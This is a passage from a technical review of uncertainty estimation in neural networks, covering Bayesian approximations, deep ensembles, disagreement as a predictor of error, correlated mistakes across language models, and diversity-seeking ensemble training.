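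$$z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. At a low temperature $t$, $z$ is close to 1 (dropped) with probability of about $r$ and close to 0 otherwise, but it changes smoothly with $r$. The method takes its name from this "concrete" distribution.

They tested it on datasets of 10 to 10,000 points from a straight line with added noise. As the data grew, the epistemic estimate fell, the noise estimate approached its true value, and the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. Those final rates are still high for fitting a line with two unknowns to 10,000 points. The networks had three layers of 1,024 units, and the entropy term is large in layers that wide.

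A recent application follows the theory less closely. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained a network with concrete dropout to imitate simulations of a car's bumper beam hitting a barrier, and compared it with an ensemble of ten. The software multiplied the entropy term by a constant, 0.001, instead of dividing it by the number of examples, so the learned dropout rate doesn't fall automatically with more data, and somebody has to choose the constant.

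Chavare concludes that the comparison shows a trade-off between accuracy and calibration and undermines the status of ensembles as the default, but the evidence is thin. In the five held-out simulations, bands of two standard deviations around the dropout prediction contained the simulated path of one point on the beam at every time step. Well-calibrated bands would contain it at about 95% of steps, so these were probably too wide. The least accurate run had the widest band, but the run with the narrowest band had above-average error.

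### Laplace, SWAG and variational inference

The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. Training with weight decay moves the weights toward a peak of the posterior, and the method centers a Gaussian there. Where the loss rises steeply around the peak, the data constrain the weights tightly and the Gaussian is narrow. The engineer stores the trained weights and a matrix of the loss's curvature, then draws weights from the Gaussian or computes the prediction by formula. For a million weights the full matrix has a trillion entries, so, as Gillis and Trappenberg explain, modern versions approximate it in factored form or restrict it to the last layer. Even a last-layer version can curb extreme overconfidence. In a typical two-class network, the score for the favored class grows with distance from the training data, and confidence approaches 100%. Under the Gaussian, the standard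 deviation of the score grows too. If it stays equal to the average score, confidence levels off at about 84%. The approximation is inaccurate when the posterior isn't shaped like a Gaussian, and it ignores every other peak.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, fits a Gaussian to the weights as they move under the noise of stochastic gradient descent late in training. It stores their average, the variance of each weight and a few recent deviations from the average, which record how weights move together. Each draw from the Gaussian is one ensemble member. Fitting the Gaussian takes little compute, but the weights stay near one solution late in training, so the draws disagree much less than independent runs, as Fort and colleagues found. MultiSWAG addresses this by repeating the procedure in several independent runs, which requires the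 training compute of a deep ensemble.

The most common form of variational inference learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters. Each prediction averages over weights drawn independently from these distributions. Ignoring correlations between weights can make the method understate uncertainty. Suppose the training inputs determine the sum of two weights but only weakly constrain their difference, so that each weight has a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is $-0.99$. The difference then has a true variance of 3.98. The best independent approximation, by the KL divergence above, gives each weight a variance of only 0.02 and the difference a variance of 0.04. Predictions on familiar inputs, which depend on the sum, are barely affected, but on an unfamiliar input that depends on the difference, the method understates the variance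 by a factor of 100.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a reference

Good benchmark scores do not show that a method approximates the posterior well. Checking this requires the posterior itself, or something very close to it. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to obtain it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, regardless of how much computation it took.

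Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape that is low where the posterior is high. It gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point using a rule that corrects for the error the steps introduce. It does not need to compute the intractable integral that normalizes the posterior. If the process runs for long enough, its samples follow the true posterior.

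Izmailov and colleagues ran the sampling on 512 specialized processors. For a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step used the whole training set. They kept 720 samples from three separate chains. In total, the sampling took more than 60 million passes through the data. This is too much computation for practical use, and they did not recommend it.

The resulting average beat a deep ensemble of 50 networks in accuracy and logarithmic loss on CIFAR-10, and it also led on film reviews. Individual samples could be very overconfident, but the average was well calibrated. For some test images, the probability given to the true label swung between nearly 1 and nearly 0 over the course of the chain.

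The approximations all gave predictions noticeably different from the reference. Deep ensembles came about as close to it as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampler that needs less compute and adds noise to ordinary training steps, and closer than standard variational inference. This ranking doesn't fit the usual labels, since deep ensembles were presented by their inventors as non-Bayesian, while variational inference was designed to approximate the Bayesian answer.

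A single chain produced predictions nearly as varied as several chains did. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, a standard test showed little difference between chains. The chains had clearly not covered the same regions of weight space, though, so even this reference is imperfect. The single-chain result qualifies what Fort and colleagues found about sampling around one solution. A connected region of good weights evidently contains very different functions, and a sampler that can follow the region's shape will reach them, while Gaussians fitted around one point stay too close to that point.

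Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference method, did slightly better than the ensemble on unfamiliar classes. When the researchers used the confidence of the averaged prediction to separate CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.881 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.853 for the ensemble. A single-network detector based on internal features reached 0.991.

### Why averaging can fail when the inputs shift

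Izmailov and colleagues then distorted the CIFAR-10 test images, as Ovadia and colleagues had done, and the reference performed worst. Deep ensembles were consistently more accurate than the reference, and a single ordinary network was also more accurate under strong distortion. This kind of change, in which the inputs shift but the rule connecting them to labels stays the same, is called covariate shift, and Bayesian methods are often recommended for handling it.

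Izmailov and other colleagues offered an explanation later in 2021. In its simplest case, some pixels never change during training. Suppose 100 border pixels are black, with the value 0, in every training image. Their weights are always multiplied by zero, so the data carry no information about those weights, and their posterior equals their prior. Each draw from the posterior therefore gives them random values, here with a prior variance of 0.2 per weight. If noise turns all 100 pixels to 1, the total input to a hidden unit changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.2} \approx 4.5$, which can be much larger than the signal from the rest of the image. In an ordinary network, weight decay has shrunk the same weights to almost nothing, so the noise has little effect.

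Averaging over draws does not correct the prediction if most of the draws misclassify the image. The same thing happens whenever some combination of input features never varies in training, even if no individual pixel is constant, because the matching combination of weights is left unconstrained.

The posterior is arguably behaving correctly here. The data provide no information about what those pixels mean, so the draws disagree, as they should if disagreement is to signal uncertainty. The problem is the prior, under which a large effect from border pixels is plausible, though anyone looking at the pictures would dismiss it. Izmailov and colleagues found that sharpening the posterior, by raising it to a power greater than 1 and renormalizing, made the predictions much more robust. That fits the explanation, since sharpening also narrows the distribution of weights that the data don't constrain.

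A better approximation of the posterior can give worse predictions on shifted inputs. The choice of prior matters most where there is little or no data. This problem also affects ordinary ensembles. Without weight decay, gradient descent would leave the border weights at their random initial values, and the members would disagree by an amount that depends on the scale of those values, as in the linear case that Young analysed.

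### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, argue that deep ensembles are approximately Bayesian. Training with weight decay has the same objective as maximizing the posterior under a Gaussian prior, so each member sits at a local peak of the posterior. If one replaces the posterior with $M$ equal spikes, one at each member's weights, the predictive average becomes the plain average of the members' predictions, and the deep ensemble formulas for mean and variance follow exactly.

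Spikes have no width, so this approximation leaves out the uncertainty around each peak. Hoffmann and Elster replace each spike with a Gaussian over the last layer's weights. The epistemic variance of a one-number regression then becomes

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\left(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\right)^2 + \gamma_m\,\|J_m(x)\|^2\right],$$

where $\gamma_m$ is the width of the $m$-th Gaussian and $J_m(x)$ measures how sensitive the member's prediction is to its last-layer weights. The widths come from a formula applied after training, so the members themselves stay as they were. The correction can only increase the epistemic variance, and the widths go to zero with unlimited data.

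The derivation shows that ensemble formulas follow from a certain approximation of the posterior, but it gives little evidence of how good that approximation is, because spikes can be placed at any set of weights. The equal weighting is a particular problem. Suppose the posterior puts 90% of its mass around one solution and 10% around another, and random starts lead to each equally often. An ensemble then gives each solution half the total weight, and training more members will not change that. A valid sampler would approach the right proportions. Izmailov and colleagues nevertheless argue from their comparison that ensembles represent the Bayesian average more faithfully than standard approximate inference does. Ensembles can have this flaw and still be more faithful, since no computationally feasible method gets the proportions right either.

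Another response is to change the ensemble. Osband and colleagues give each member a second network with random weights that never train. The member's output is

$$f_m(x) = g_m(x) + \beta\,h_m(x),$$

where $h_m$ is the frozen network, $g_m$ is the trainable one and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training adjusts $g_m$ until the sum fits the data, so on familiar inputs it cancels most of the difference between the frozen parts. Elsewhere nothing forces it to, and the members go on disagreeing.

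They wanted to fix a weakness of bagging. If an agent has received no reward so far, every resample of its data contains only zero rewards, so the members can all learn to predict zero everywhere, and the agent has no reason to explore. The frozen networks add uncertainty that doesn't come from the data. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, the trained members are exact samples from the posterior if each starts from its own draw from the prior and trains on outcomes with fresh noise added, with the right amount of weight decay. This guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, and the choice of $\beta$ determines how large the disagreement will be far from the data.

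Nothing in ordinary ensemble training prevents two members from learning the same function. In 2021, D'Angelo and Fortuin proposed repulsive ensembles, which add a force to each training step that pushes members apart when their weights or predictions become too similar. They derived the force from the KL divergence to the posterior, and in an idealized limit the distribution of members converges to the posterior. Steger and colleagues later applied repulsion between predictions to ensembles whose members share everything except the last layer.

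Calling an ordinary deep ensemble Bayesian therefore guarantees little about its disagreement. It is better treated as a rough approximation that has compared well with a very compute-intensive reference on small image and text classifiers.

### Adapters for language models

Training several large language models from scratch is out of reach for most users, so approximations for them usually start from one pretrained model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes such a model without changing its weights. It adds to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ the product of two thin matrices:

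$$W = W_0 + BA .$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. A LoRA ensemble, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains several pairs of $B$ and $A$ from different random starts and compares their predictions. Five adapters add about 2% to the storage of each adapted matrix, but every prediction takes five passes.

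The saving comes with less disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on small models that predict text one byte at a time. They continued training from a partly trained model, either updating all the weights or training only adapters. Pairs of adapters disagreed a quarter to half as much as pairs of fully updated copies. The fully updated copies in turn disagreed less than independent models, because they had shared most of their training. Larger adapters predicted better, but even very large ones disagreed less than half as much as fully updated copies.

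Mühlematter and colleagues, also in 2026, reported good diversity and calibration for LoRA ensembles in classification. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that this is compatible with their own finding, because they compared LoRA ensembles with separately pretrained models, while Mühlematter and colleagues compared them with other ways of fine-tuning one shared model. Adapters may well show what the fine-tuning examples leave open, such as where to draw the line between two categories of support ticket, but they are much less likely to show what the pretrained model never learned.

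Laplace methods for language models have the same limitation. Yang and colleagues (2024) fine-tune one adapter and then fit a Gaussian over its weights, which avoids training several adapters. Samples from this Gaussian vary around a single fine-tuned solution, and the pretrained weights stay fixed. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that such methods should therefore miss diversity too, though they measured diversity only for adapter ensembles.

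Even an exact posterior covers only the functions that the chosen architecture can represent. Suppose someone fits straight lines to a curve. With a million data points, the posterior variance will be small and there will be almost no doubt about which line is best, but every plausible line will still miss the curve in the same places. Drawing more samples, by any of these methods, will describe the best line more precisely but won't reveal this error.

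## When disagreement predicts error, and when every member is wrong together

Disagreement between neural networks often reveals more of their error than disagreement between straight lines fitted to a curve. When test data resemble the training data, two networks can disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data from different random seeds and measured how often the two gave different labels to new images. This disagreement rate can be measured without correct labels, and it came close to the test error, the share of new images that a network gets wrong.

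Two networks' disagreement rate need not match their error rate. If each is wrong on 10% of the images, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% of the images, if their mistakes are identical, to 20%, if they never err on the same image. Nakkiran and Bansal found in 2020 that the rates nearly match when the networks train on separate datasets. Jiang and colleagues found only slightly less disagreement when the networks trained on the same images, though they had expected far less. On CIFAR-10, SVHN and the harder, 100-class CIFAR-100, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Disagreement also tracked small differences in error between networks with different settings, such as width or batch size.

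### Why the rates match

Jiang and colleagues prove that the rates are equal, on average over training runs, if the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated. Each run in this ensemble casts one vote. Let $q_k(x)$ be the share of runs that give input $x$ the label $k$. Two independent runs both choose $k$ with probability $q_k(x)^2$, so the expected disagreement rate is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-\sum_k q_k(x)^2\right].$$

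A run is right when it chooses the true label $Y$, so the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-\sum_k q_k(x)\,\mathbb{1}[Y=k]\right],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[Y=k]$ is 1 if $k$ is the true label and 0 otherwise. Now collect every pair of an input and a label for which 80% of the runs choose that label. Calibration means that the label is correct in 80% of these pairs, so the indicator averages 0.8 there, the same as $q_k(x)$. The same reasoning applies at every other level of support. Replacing the indicator with $q_k(x)$ turns the second expression into the first.

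Suppose 80% of runs label a certain kind of picture a cow and 20% label it a camel. Two random runs disagree with probability $1 - 0.64 - 0.04 = 0.32$. If the votes are calibrated, 80% of these pictures show cows, and a random run errs with probability $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. If only half of them show cows, the error rises to 0.5 but the disagreement is still 0.32. If every run labels cows on beaches as camels, the error on those pictures is 1 and the disagreement is 0.

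The equality concerns averages over a whole set of inputs. It can estimate how many answers are wrong without showing which ones.

The proof works for any distribution of inputs, including one that differs from the training data, as long as the ensemble is calibrated on it. This condition is hard to meet on unfamiliar inputs, because training doesn't ensure that the ensemble's votes match the labels there. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on PACS, a collection of photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, training on one style and testing on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the disagreement rate roughly matched the error rate in all but three combinations: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. Networks that started from random weights often did worse. This is surprising, because one would expect shared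 pretraining to make two networks too similar to disagree as often as they err.

In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) doubt that the theory is useful in practice. They found that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, so the error estimate is least reliable when the error is likely to be high. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly.

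Baek and colleagues proposed a partial way around this in 2022. Across many models, accuracy on shifted data often rises in a straight line with accuracy on familiar data, once both are on a suitable scale. They found that in these cases, agreement between pairs of models follows nearly the same line. Researchers can therefore fit the line using agreement, which requires no labels, and use it to predict accuracy on shifted data from accuracy on familiar data. When accuracy did not follow a line, agreement generally did not either, so the absence of a line in agreement gives some warning that the method will fail. But the pattern has only been observed empirically, and a new kind of shift could break it.

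### How much error can remain

A short calculation shows how shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose each of $M$ members predicts a number, and its error has mean 0 and variance $v$ across inputs. Suppose also that the errors of any two members have correlation $r$, so their covariance is $rv$. The error of the averaged prediction then has variance

$$\frac{Mv + M(M-1)rv}{M^2} = v\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right).$$

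Suppose $v = 1$ and $r = 0.36$. The error variance is then 1 for a single member, 0.49 for five and 0.36 for infinitely many. If the errors were uncorrelated, five members would reduce the variance to 0.2, and adding more would bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

Under the same assumptions, the expected variance between the members' predictions is $v(1-r)(M-1)/M$, which is 0.51 for the five members. This disagreement and the error of the average always add up to $v$. If the correlation rises to 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.08 and the error of the average rises to 0.92. So when two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one with less disagreement makes larger errors after averaging.

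People usually take low disagreement within an ensemble on a given input as a sign that the prediction is probably right, and it often is. But if the members of one ensemble disagree less than those of another, they may just be more similar to each other.

### Visible and invisible uncertainty

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of language models' error can be detected from model disagreement. They start with a model's logarithmic loss on the text that comes next. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, $E$, because text is not fully predictable. The rest of a model's loss is reducible, and for a calibrated model they identify it with epistemic uncertainty.

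Let $\bar L$ be the average loss of the members and $L_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of their combined prediction. Then

$$\bar L - E = \left(\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}\right) + \left(L_{\text{ens}} - E\right).$$

The first term on the right is the spread, the loss that combining the members removes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it visible because it is zero when the members agree and grows as their predictions move apart. The second term is invisible and includes every mistake the members share, for instance because no network of their size could represent the right prediction or because they all lacked the same data.

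Most of the analysis combines members by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to 1. With this rule, the spread on any piece of text depends only on the members' predictions, not on which word follows. Ordinary averaging and mutual information gave similar trends.

They computed the spread for 72 ensembles of public models and for their own small models, which predict text one byte at a time. The largest public models had 671 billion parameters each. Some of the public ensembles differed only in their random seeds, while others mixed releases, training recipes or architectures. The test text came from an August 2026 web crawl, to limit overlap with the training data. The table shows results for three model families whose members differ only in their random seeds. Losses are in nats per byte, the spread is corrected for the small number of members,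 and the visible share assumes a floor of 0.334.

| Family | Parameters per member | Average loss | Spread | Visible share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 0.915 | 0.047 | 8.1% |
| Pythia | 405 million | 0.588 | 0.030 | 11.7% |
| DataDecide | 7 million | 1.064 | 0.038 | 5.3% |
| DataDecide | 1.28 billion | 0.510 | 0.021 | 11.8% |
| Delphi | 447 million | 0.665 | 0.031 | 9.3% |
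| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.016 | 14.4% |

In these ensembles, at least 85% of the reducible loss did not show up as disagreement between members, which seriously limits the use of disagreement as a measure of everything a language model doesn't know.

Both parts shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster in every model family. The spread falls roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ is between 0.08 and 0.20, depending on the family. Making the models ten times larger cuts the spread by 17% to 37% and the invisible part by 32% to 53%. Disagreement therefore shrinks in absolute terms but accounts for a growing share of the remaining error.

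More training data had much less effect. In the byte-level models, the spread barely changed once training passed about 25 bytes of text per parameter. The kind of text mattered more. Ensembles generally disagreed more on chess games, folk tunes in musical notation, chemical formulas and formal proofs than on ordinary web text.

The size of the visible share, unlike the spread, depends on the floor, which nobody can measure directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted curves to the losses of models of different sizes and got a best estimate of 0.317 nats per byte. They considered floors from 0.260 up to 0.334, which was the lowest loss any model they tested had achieved. With a floor of 0.260, the visible share of the largest Delphi ensemble would be 8.7% instead of 14.4%. The growth of the share is less sensitive to the floor. In the public families, it would reverse only if the floor were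 below a threshold that ranges from 0.14 to 0.20 depending on the family.

Extrapolated to a trillion parameters, the fits give visible shares of 13% to 33%. These figures are speculative because a power law for the total reducible loss fits the measured losses equally well, but eventually gives a visible share above 100%, which is impossible. Still, even the most favorable central estimate leaves two thirds of the reducible loss invisible.

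### What shared training costs

Engineers can save compute by training one language model up to some point, copying it, and training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this late branching. They branched byte-level models at four points in training and compared the copies' final spread with that of models trained separately from the start.

If the copies share the first $b$ bytes out of a total of $T$, the share of the spread that they lose is approximately

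$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

Sharing the first half of training between ensemble members reduces their spread by about 63%, and sharing the first 90% reduces it by about 82%. For an ensemble of two, sharing the first half saves only a quarter of the training compute, which is a poor trade for the lost spread.

The formula is a fit to one parent model at each of several sizes, the largest with 170 million parameters. It fits reasonably well within the measured range, where copies that split after 62.5% of training kept between 25% and 38% of the spread of separate models. It can't be right for copies that share all their training, because they would be identical and have no spread, but the formula gives a loss of 86% of the spread rather than all of it.

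The models' weights settle early in training. Copies that split after only 0.5% of training ended with weights correlated at 0.37 to 0.58, and kept about 90% or more of the spread. Copies that split after 62.5% ended with a correlation of at least 0.94. Reward models and adapters usually start from one pretrained model, so the members of those ensembles have typically shared much more training than this. But the law describes continued training on the same kind of text, and may not hold exactly for fine-tuning on a new task.

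### One larger model or several smaller ones

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) accept that ensembles improve on their individual members, but argue that a single larger network can provide the same benefits. They trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then compared disagreement on familiar images with disagreement on shifted ones, which included photographs from other collections and artificially distorted images.

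As in earlier work, the members disagreed more on the shifted images. Abe and colleagues then grouped the images by how uncertain the members were on average, using

$$U = 1 - \sum_c p(c)^2,$$

which is 0 when a network gives one class all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Among images with the same average $U$, disagreement was almost the same whether the images were familiar or shifted. The extra disagreement on shifted images came with extra uncertainty in each member, which a single network can report without an ensemble.

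They also compared combining four copies of a small network, trained with different seeds, with training a single wider network. Both methods reached almost the same Brier score and tended to improve the predictions for the same images. Since the gain from averaging equals the disagreement, the members disagreed most where a larger network would have done better. This fits the definition of epistemic uncertainty as something a better model could reduce. It also suggests that disagreement mostly identifies uncertainty that a larger network would have resolved.

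The argument is strongest for shifts like those they tested, where the images still belong to the training classes. It is weaker for inputs from outside those classes, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. It also doesn't fit McAfee and Barnes's El Niño forecasts for a warmer climate, where disagreement stayed more reliable than the networks' own noise estimates.

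Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that ensembles should eventually beat larger models. Compare $M$ members of $N$ parameters each with one model of $MN$ parameters trained on the same data, which takes about the same compute. The larger model's advantage over an average member is $a(1-M^{-\alpha})N^{-\alpha}$, where $a$ and $\alpha$ describe how loss falls with size. The ensemble's advantage over an average member is its spread, $c(1-1/M)N^{-\gamma}$. The ensemble therefore wins when

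$$N > \left[\frac{a\left(1-M^{-\alpha}\right)}{c\left(1-1/M\right)}\right]^{1/(\alpha-\gamma)}.$$

Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\gamma$ in their measurements, the advantage of the larger model shrinks faster, so the ensemble must be better beyond some size if both power laws hold that far. That size is very uncertain. For pairs of Pythia models, it is between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member, depending on the floor. For pairs of DataDecide models at equal training compute, it is between 20 billion and 750 billion.

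Most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured on ordinary text still had a higher loss than the larger model, although the gap generally narrowed with size. In one test, a pair of 371-million-parameter models beat a single 759-million-parameter model trained on the same data. But a 598-million-parameter model tied with the pair when it was trained on more data, using about as much compute as the pair. Ensembles did better on the specialized texts, where their members disagreed more. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Konwoo Kim and others in which ensembles beat larger language models when training reused the same data many times.

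The measurements so far mostly support Abe and colleagues on accuracy for familiar text. The case for ensembles is stronger for finding where a model is likely to be wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth and tested how well different scores predicted the reducible loss at each point in a text. In the largest ensembles from four public families, spread explained between 27% and 54% of the variation, while the entropy of a single member explained between 10% and 27%. In the byte-level models, entropy was the better predictor at every size. If the stronger model shares a mistake with the members, this test doesn't count it as an error.

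### When disagreement shrinks without learning

Disagreement can fall even when the networks have learned nothing new. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10, divided them into groups and treated each group's average prediction as a single member. If the networks' predictions have variance $s^2$, the averages of independent groups of eight have variance $s^2/8$. As the groups grew, their disagreement on images of house numbers collapsed, although the networks and their training data had not changed. Disagreement also gradually became worse at separating house numbers from familiar images.

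Kirsch suggests that something similar happens inside wide networks, which may act as ensembles because they add up the contributions of many units. In tests on handwritten digits, the mutual information between networks fell as they got wider, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also split large image models into smaller parts and recovered some of the lost disagreement, though he notes that other explanations could fit the results.

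The wider networks detected unfamiliar inputs at least as well as the narrower ones. When Kirsch tested them on pictures of clothing, the AUROC rose slightly with width. The disagreement scores kept their order but moved closer together, so an engineer who set a threshold on small networks and applied it to large ones would flag too few inputs.

He links the hypothesis to a theory of infinitely wide networks in which, under restrictive conditions, every random initialization leads to the same function. The ensemble members still disagree in the linear case that Young analysed.

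Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found less disagreement in larger models, but those models predicted text much better than the smaller ones, so part of the decline probably reflects real learning. This doesn't explain the decline in Kirsch's digit classifiers, whose accuracy hardly changed. Interpreting a fall in disagreement therefore also requires measuring the error on labelled data.

Some architectures make ensemble members agree at any size. Graph neural networks process nodes and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In the most common type, each layer combines a node's features with messages from its neighbors, which tends to make neighboring nodes more alike. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets. Compared with a single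 network, an ensemble raised the probability given to the correct answers by less than 1% on the graph classification tasks and by about 5% on most of the regression tasks. On standard image benchmarks, the increase is about 20%.

The members converged to nearly the same predictions regardless of their starting weights. Using ten members instead of five made almost no difference, and the ensembles did no better on shifted data. On a road network with traffic speeds, the logarithmic loss was 2.51 for one network and 2.39 for the ensemble. A constant prediction based only on the mean and variance of the training speeds scored better, at 1.37.

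Vieira and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how much the members can vary, which ties their agreement to the smoothing. The bound suggests that members should disagree more on graphs where neighboring nodes tend to have different values. The largest improvement, about 14%, came from such a dataset, but the improvement varied a lot between runs.

### Mistakes that different developers' models share

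Different seeds add little variety, so one might instead compare language models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these models differ in practice by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

On the public Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a public Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, but even after allowing for these factors, more accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often. Progress in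 accuracy may therefore be making models from different companies less useful as checks on each other.

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would also tend to fall for the same trick question. Errors in the answer key could add to this agreement, because accurate models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. This might explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

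*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. Among cases where at least one of two models is wrong, it measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. It compares this share with an expected value that accounts for how often each model errs and how often other models' wrong answers match on the same question. A wrong answer that many models choose therefore raises both the score and the baseline. This helps explain why models fail together, but shared errors can mislead someone who relies on the models' agreement, whatever the cause.

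A language model grading another model's answers marks a wrong answer as correct if it has made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues scored each model by how often it matched a grader's own answers and found that graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer. Graders underestimated stronger models because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had missed themselves.

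*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77, and hardly changed when the study excluded questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. With $r = 0.77$ in the formula for averaged errors, averaging three forecasters with equal error variances would leave 85% of the error variance of a single one. The study cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.2, averaging three people would leave 47%.

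Some of the 0.77 correlation may come from unavoidable error, which no ensemble could remove, rather than from false beliefs the models share. If two forecasters both correctly give an event a 60% chance, their errors match each other whether or not it happens.

Majority votes, like averages, can fail when models share the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the votes alone don't show which one, and some of the answers that only one model got right were probably lucky guesses. The comparison with the best single model slightly favours that model, since identifying it requires labelled questions.

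## Training models to disagree outside the training data

Models trained from different random seeds make many of the same errors, and so do even models from different companies. Some researchers therefore use diversity-seeking training, which rewards models for fitting the labelled data while disagreeing on other inputs. They hope to find rules that an ordinary ensemble misses. For example, one model might classify animals by shape and another by background.

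### Why new seeds rarely produce new rules

Gradient descent tends to produce networks that rely on the simplest predictive feature, even when a more complex feature predicts the labels equally well or better. This tendency, called simplicity bias, is often useful because simple rules are less likely to overfit. But Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Agree to Disagree* that it also leads networks to use textures and backgrounds instead of shapes. Such a network can be confident about an unfamiliar input because it ignores the complex features that contradict the simple one.

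A new seed changes the starting weights but not this bias. Shah and colleagues built a test for it in 2020, MNIST-CIFAR, in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In training, every 0 appears with a car and every 1 with a truck, so a network can classify every image correctly from either the digit or the vehicle. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tested networks on images that mixed the pairs and found that those trained in the ordinary way did no better than guessing when the vehicle was the correct label.

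Ensemble members can also agree because they all combine the available features in the same way. In another of Lee and colleagues' tests, the inputs had three dimensions, and independently trained models all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three. None came close to using a single dimension. Fort and colleagues found that independent runs disagree more than models sampled around one solution, but much of that disagreement may consist of different mistakes under the same broad rule.

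Lee and colleagues describe what an ensemble should cover with a set of near-optimal functions. If $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the expected loss of a function $f$ on the training distribution $p$, and $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function the architecture can represent, the set is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Suppose the loss is the error rate and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Any two functions in the set then give different labels to at most 2% of inputs from the training distribution, but they can differ completely on pictures of beaches.

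The set is too large to search, so Lee and colleagues narrow the problem with a pool of unlabelled inputs from the target distribution, where people will use the model. They treat two functions as the same if they give the same labels to the whole pool. This makes functions easy to compare, but it ignores differences that appear only on inputs outside the pool.

### DivDis and independent heads

Their method, DivDis, trains one network with a shared backbone and several heads. The backbone turns an image into features, and each head is a small final layer that turns the features into a prediction. The heads play the role of ensemble members. Training minimizes

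$$\sum_i C_i + \lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I_{ij} + \lambda_2\sum_i R_i,$$

where $i$ and $j$ number the heads, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights that the engineer chooses. In the first term, $C_i$ is head $i$'s usual logarithmic loss on the labelled data, which keeps every head accurate there. The other two terms use only the unlabelled pool.

The middle term is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads:

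$$I_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} p_{ij}(a,b)\log\frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}.$$

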